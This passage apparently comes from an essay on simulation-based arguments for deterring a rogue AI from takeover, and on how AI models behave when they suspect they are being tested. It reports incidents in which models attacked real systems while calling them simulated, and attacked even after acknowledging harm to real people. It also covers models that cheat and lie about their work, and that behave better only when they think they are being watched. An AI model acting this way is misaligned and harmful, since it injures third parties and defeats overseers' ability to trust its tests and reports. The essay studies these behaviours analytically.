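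Soares also objects that the simulators don't know which AI to imitate. Even a rich civilisation could simulate only a tiny fraction of the enormous number of possible rogue AIs, so any particular AI should think it much more likely that it arose naturally. Matolcsi answers that a young AI doesn't know which worlds arise naturally any better than the simulators do. It may be surprised by its planet's gravity or its creator's name, but these details are just as surprising whether or not it is in a simulation, so they give it no reason to change its mind. Neither persuaded the other, and both were willing to bet $100 on what a panel of judges would decide.

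I think Matolcsi's reply is right about an AI that can't tell natural worlds from invented ones, which is the case he set out to discuss. It is weaker when applied to an AI that is better than its simulators at judging which histories are likely.

The offer is worthless unless someone eventually honours it. Wei Dai objected that people today can't bind their successors, just as a child can't bind the adult they become to spend a fortune on comic books. Matolcsi answered that the adult might well keep a promise to spend a hundred-millionth of that fortune. The AI also wouldn't need to be very confident that the promise would be kept. If it thought there was only an even chance that anyone would run the simulations, the successful civilisations could compensate by promising twice as much.

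Dai's objection is stronger once a civilisation has survived, because it no longer needs the deal and its members may have better uses for ten planets than giving them to a simulated paperclip maker. Matolcsi wants to commit himself partly because he expects to be tempted to back out later.

A rogue AI could also run counter-simulations, in which young AIs gain nothing by sparing the Earth. One commenter thought the rogue AI would easily win, because it would expect to control far more of the universe than humanity did. Matolcsi replies that running the simulations takes few resources compared with the planets given as rewards. An AI that cares only about the number of planets wouldn't give up more than one planet to save one, while some people would give up many more than that to save everyone they know. Other simulators might want something else, but he expects the descendants of a successful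 humanity to be among the first that a young AI thinks of.

Leaving people alive might also delay the AI's expansion into space. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that one part in five billion of the reachable universe becomes unreachable every year. Competition from aliens might raise the yearly loss to one part in a hundred million. That is far more than ten planets, but Matolcsi thinks enough people would agree to compensate the AI for that loss. He doesn't claim that the offer would stop an AI from killing many people while it took over, since an AI in a hurry might accept a smaller reward.

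Matolcsi thinks people are probably simulated too, but he tentatively concludes that this shouldn't change how they live. If we are in a simulation of the kind he proposes, the simulators are testing the AI and they may not expect anything in particular from us.

### Copies that people really do test

Developers already copy AI models and judge what the copies do. A language model is a file of numbers, so a copy can be exact, and in a text-only task the model's entire input can be saved in a file too. Testers can stop a run, change one line and restart it from there as many times as they like. Premise 1, which is hard to satisfy for Dave, is therefore true of these models.

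Premise 2 is also true. In 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million transcripts of tests, training and other internal work for runs that had reached the internet by mistake.

Nobody knows whether premise 3 is true, since estimates of the probability that current language models are conscious range from almost zero to about 0.8. A model that isn't conscious may still have reason to care how a test turns out if, like Nelson's rogue AI, it has goals that don't depend on its own experience.

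Whether premise 4 holds depends on the situation. A model also works for real customers, so a large number of tests doesn't show that it is being tested now. A request for a soup recipe probably comes from a real user. An unguarded opportunity to commit a serious crime is more suspicious, because testers can stage thousands of them while few real users present one. Unlike Dave's copies, though, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested, because test scenes often contain artificial details. A model that notices them has evidence that the original in Dave's story could never have had.

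The consequences of a test also fall on someone other than the model being tested. The run usually ends when the task does, regardless of how the model behaved, and the developers use the result to train later versions or decide what to release. The model is therefore much like the simulated chooser in Newcomb's problem, who never gets to spend the money. Premise 5 gives it a reason to please the testers only if it cares about what happens after the run. Premise 6 is easier to accept here than it was for Armstrong's AI, because testers benefit from acting on what they learn.

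### Models that thought nothing was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into other people's systems. An outside partner had built security exercises and told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In at least two of the cases, the model was acting in the real world but called it a simulation, which is the opposite of the mistake Dave fears.

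In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. To test whether it could have identified them as real, Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the run separately. The copies classified 79 per cent of the pieces as signs of a real system. During the run, the model had clearly identified such signs only about 1 per cent of the time.

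Investigators also paused the run at many points and asked the model whether it might be affecting anything real. Shortly after it settled on a harmful plan, up to 88 per cent of its answers acknowledged that it might. That share fell to about 15 per cent as the run went on, and later to almost zero. In a separate test, the model admitted possible harm 27 per cent of the time when investigators described its answer as a private note, and 13 per cent of the time when they did not.

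The next step was to change the record of the run and restart the model from there. The table gives the results for Mythos 5.

| What the investigators added | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Signs that the target was real | It was far more likely to say that the target might be real (88 per cent, up from 11), but it continued about as often as before |
| A line stating outright that the target was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route, though in 22 per cent of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing |
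| A reminder of what the task allowed, just before the next action | It stopped 90 per cent of the time |
| The same reminder three turns earlier | It stopped 40 per cent of the time |
| No reminder | It never stopped |

If the belief that nothing was real had been driving Mythos 5's behavior, weakening that belief should have made the model more cautious. The first row suggests that the belief was partly an excuse for what the model was already doing. Anthropic also found hints in the model's internal activity that it had doubts it didn't express, but considers this evidence inconclusive.

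Belief seemed to matter more in another of the cases, which involved an unreleased research model. That model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, wrongly concluded that it was a sealed replica, and stopped its attack when it recognised the name of a real company. When the investigators replayed the moment of recognition, the model backed down within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. It always backed down if they began its reasoning with a statement that the situation was real, and never did if the statement was that the internet was simulated. A third model, Claude Opus 4.7, knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise allowed the attack, so doubt about reality can't explain its behaviour.

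The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July 2026. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its testers had deliberately given the models open internet access and disabled some safety filters. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations. AISI found that no harm resulted.

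In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulated copies of the original test. Mythos 5 often reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the exercise, and gave bad reasons for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly. AISI (2026) found that telling the model its target was a real person with no connection to the test didn't lower the rate of attacks.

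That result seems to conflict with Anthropic's, in which a plain statement that the target was real stopped Mythos 5 from using its original route. The two teams used different scenarios and wording. Timing may also have mattered, because Anthropic put its statement directly before the model's next action, and its reminder about the task's limits lost much of its effect within three turns.

### Whether suspicion improves conduct

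In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30 per cent of the time. The two newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so the test doesn't show whether they would hold back in a real system.

Anthropic suspects that changes in training explain at least part of the improvement. But newer Claude models also say more often that somebody is testing them, and XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explanation is right. Newer models from other companies haven't always improved. In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than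 OpenAI's earlier models had.

A small experiment from November 2026 comes closer to isolating the effect of suspicion. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong user peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task designed to tempt them to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line telling the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave.

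| Model | Cheated without the line | Cheated with the line |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The line made little difference to the older model but cut the newer one's cheating by about four fifths. Fable 5.2 also cheated very little on most of peralice's other traps. But it exploited a flawed scoring system in an ordinary programming task, and it seemed to lie about its work about as often as Claude Opus 5.5. It may have learned to recognise traps more than to be honest. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

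These results are compatible because "this isn't real" and "somebody is judging you" are different messages. Dave hears both, because his AI tells him that he may be simulated and which choice it will punish. The models in the security exercises were told that nothing was real, and they probably treated success at the exercise as the standard they would be judged by, which gave them a reason to continue. Fable 5.2 behaved better when the line in peralice's prompt told it that its behaviour was under examination.

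Nelson's and Matolcsi's schemes therefore need an AI to believe that it may be in a simulation and that the simulators care how it treats the people around it, and to give the second belief weight when it acts. An AI that held only the first belief might treat those people as props, as Mythos 5 did. Järviniemi and colleagues found that a model can state that an action would harm real people and take it anyway, so an AI that accepted Matolcsi's argument in conversation might still ignore it during a takeover.

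### What a test can measure when the model suspects one

*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as its makers intend) in 96 per cent of cases. The model may have considered this without believing it or acting on it. But a tester who wants to know how the model behaves when the thought never occurs to it can learn from only about 4 per cent of runs, or fewer than two on average in a set of 43.

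Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 per cent of runs when it considers that it may be in a test and in 50 per cent when it doesn't. At AISI's rate, the tests would show misconduct in

$$0.96\times1\%+0.04\times50\%\approx3\%$$

of all runs. A model that misbehaved 3 per cent of the time whatever it thought would produce the same total, although it would be far safer in ordinary use. Testers can separate the two by comparing runs with and without suspicion, but only if the model's stated thoughts are a reliable guide to what it suspects.

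Anthropic tries to work around this by looking inside the model. For each transcript in its audit of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity looked for signs that it was treating the situation as a test, and a judge then scored how far this had shaped what it did. The judge found that it had shaped a real choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that the company doesn't report whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't use the 43 per cent figure to work out how far to adjust the test results.

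Cheema uses the term *evaluation invariance* for the extent to which a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is in a test. Anthropic asks Claude for this in the document that sets out its intended character. Anthropic allows Claude to point out that it may be in a test but advises it to "behave as if the consequences may be real". Claude is thus supposed to act as if it might be the original, which is nearly the reverse of the advice to Dave to act as if he were a copy.

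A model's suspicion that it is being tested weakens evidence of good behaviour more than evidence of bad behaviour. If a model behaves well when it thinks it is being watched, that is little evidence of what it would do unobserved. After testing two earlier models in April 2026 and finding no spontaneous sabotage of safety research, AISI said it couldn't rule out that they had behaved differently because they knew about the test. But a model that does harm because it thinks nothing is real may do the same in the real world whenever it mistakes it for a simulation, as at least two Claude models seem to have done. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise testers to count such behaviour as important evidence against a model even when it states in its reasoning that the victims are simulated.
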